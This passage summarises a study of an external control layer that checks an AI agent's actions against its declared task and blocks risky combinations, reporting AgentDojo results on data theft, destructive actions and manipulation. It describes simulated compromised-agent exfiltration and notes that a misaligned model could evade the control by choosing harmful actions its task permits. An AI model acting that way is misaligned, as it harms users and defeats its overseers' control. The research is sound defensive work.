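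In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) tested a design that doesn't trust any model. Software outside the agent compares each action with the task declared at the start and with everything the agent has done since. It can forbid combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an external message, even if the agent is allowed to do each separately. To simulate a compromised model, Muruaga inserted the harmful action directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result didn't depend on whether an attack would have fooled the model.

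With the controls in place, none of AgentDojo's data thefts succeeded, compared with 75% to 100% without them, depending on the setting. Comparing actions with the declared task also reduced destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. Task completion fell by 8.6 percentage points in one configuration and 13.9 in another.

This is the most relevant of these benchmarks for an untrusted AI, though Muruaga was testing their own design. The inserted actions came from existing attack collections and weren't chosen to fit the rules. A misaligned model could look for a harmful action that its task permits, and Muruaga says the design cannot control that choice.
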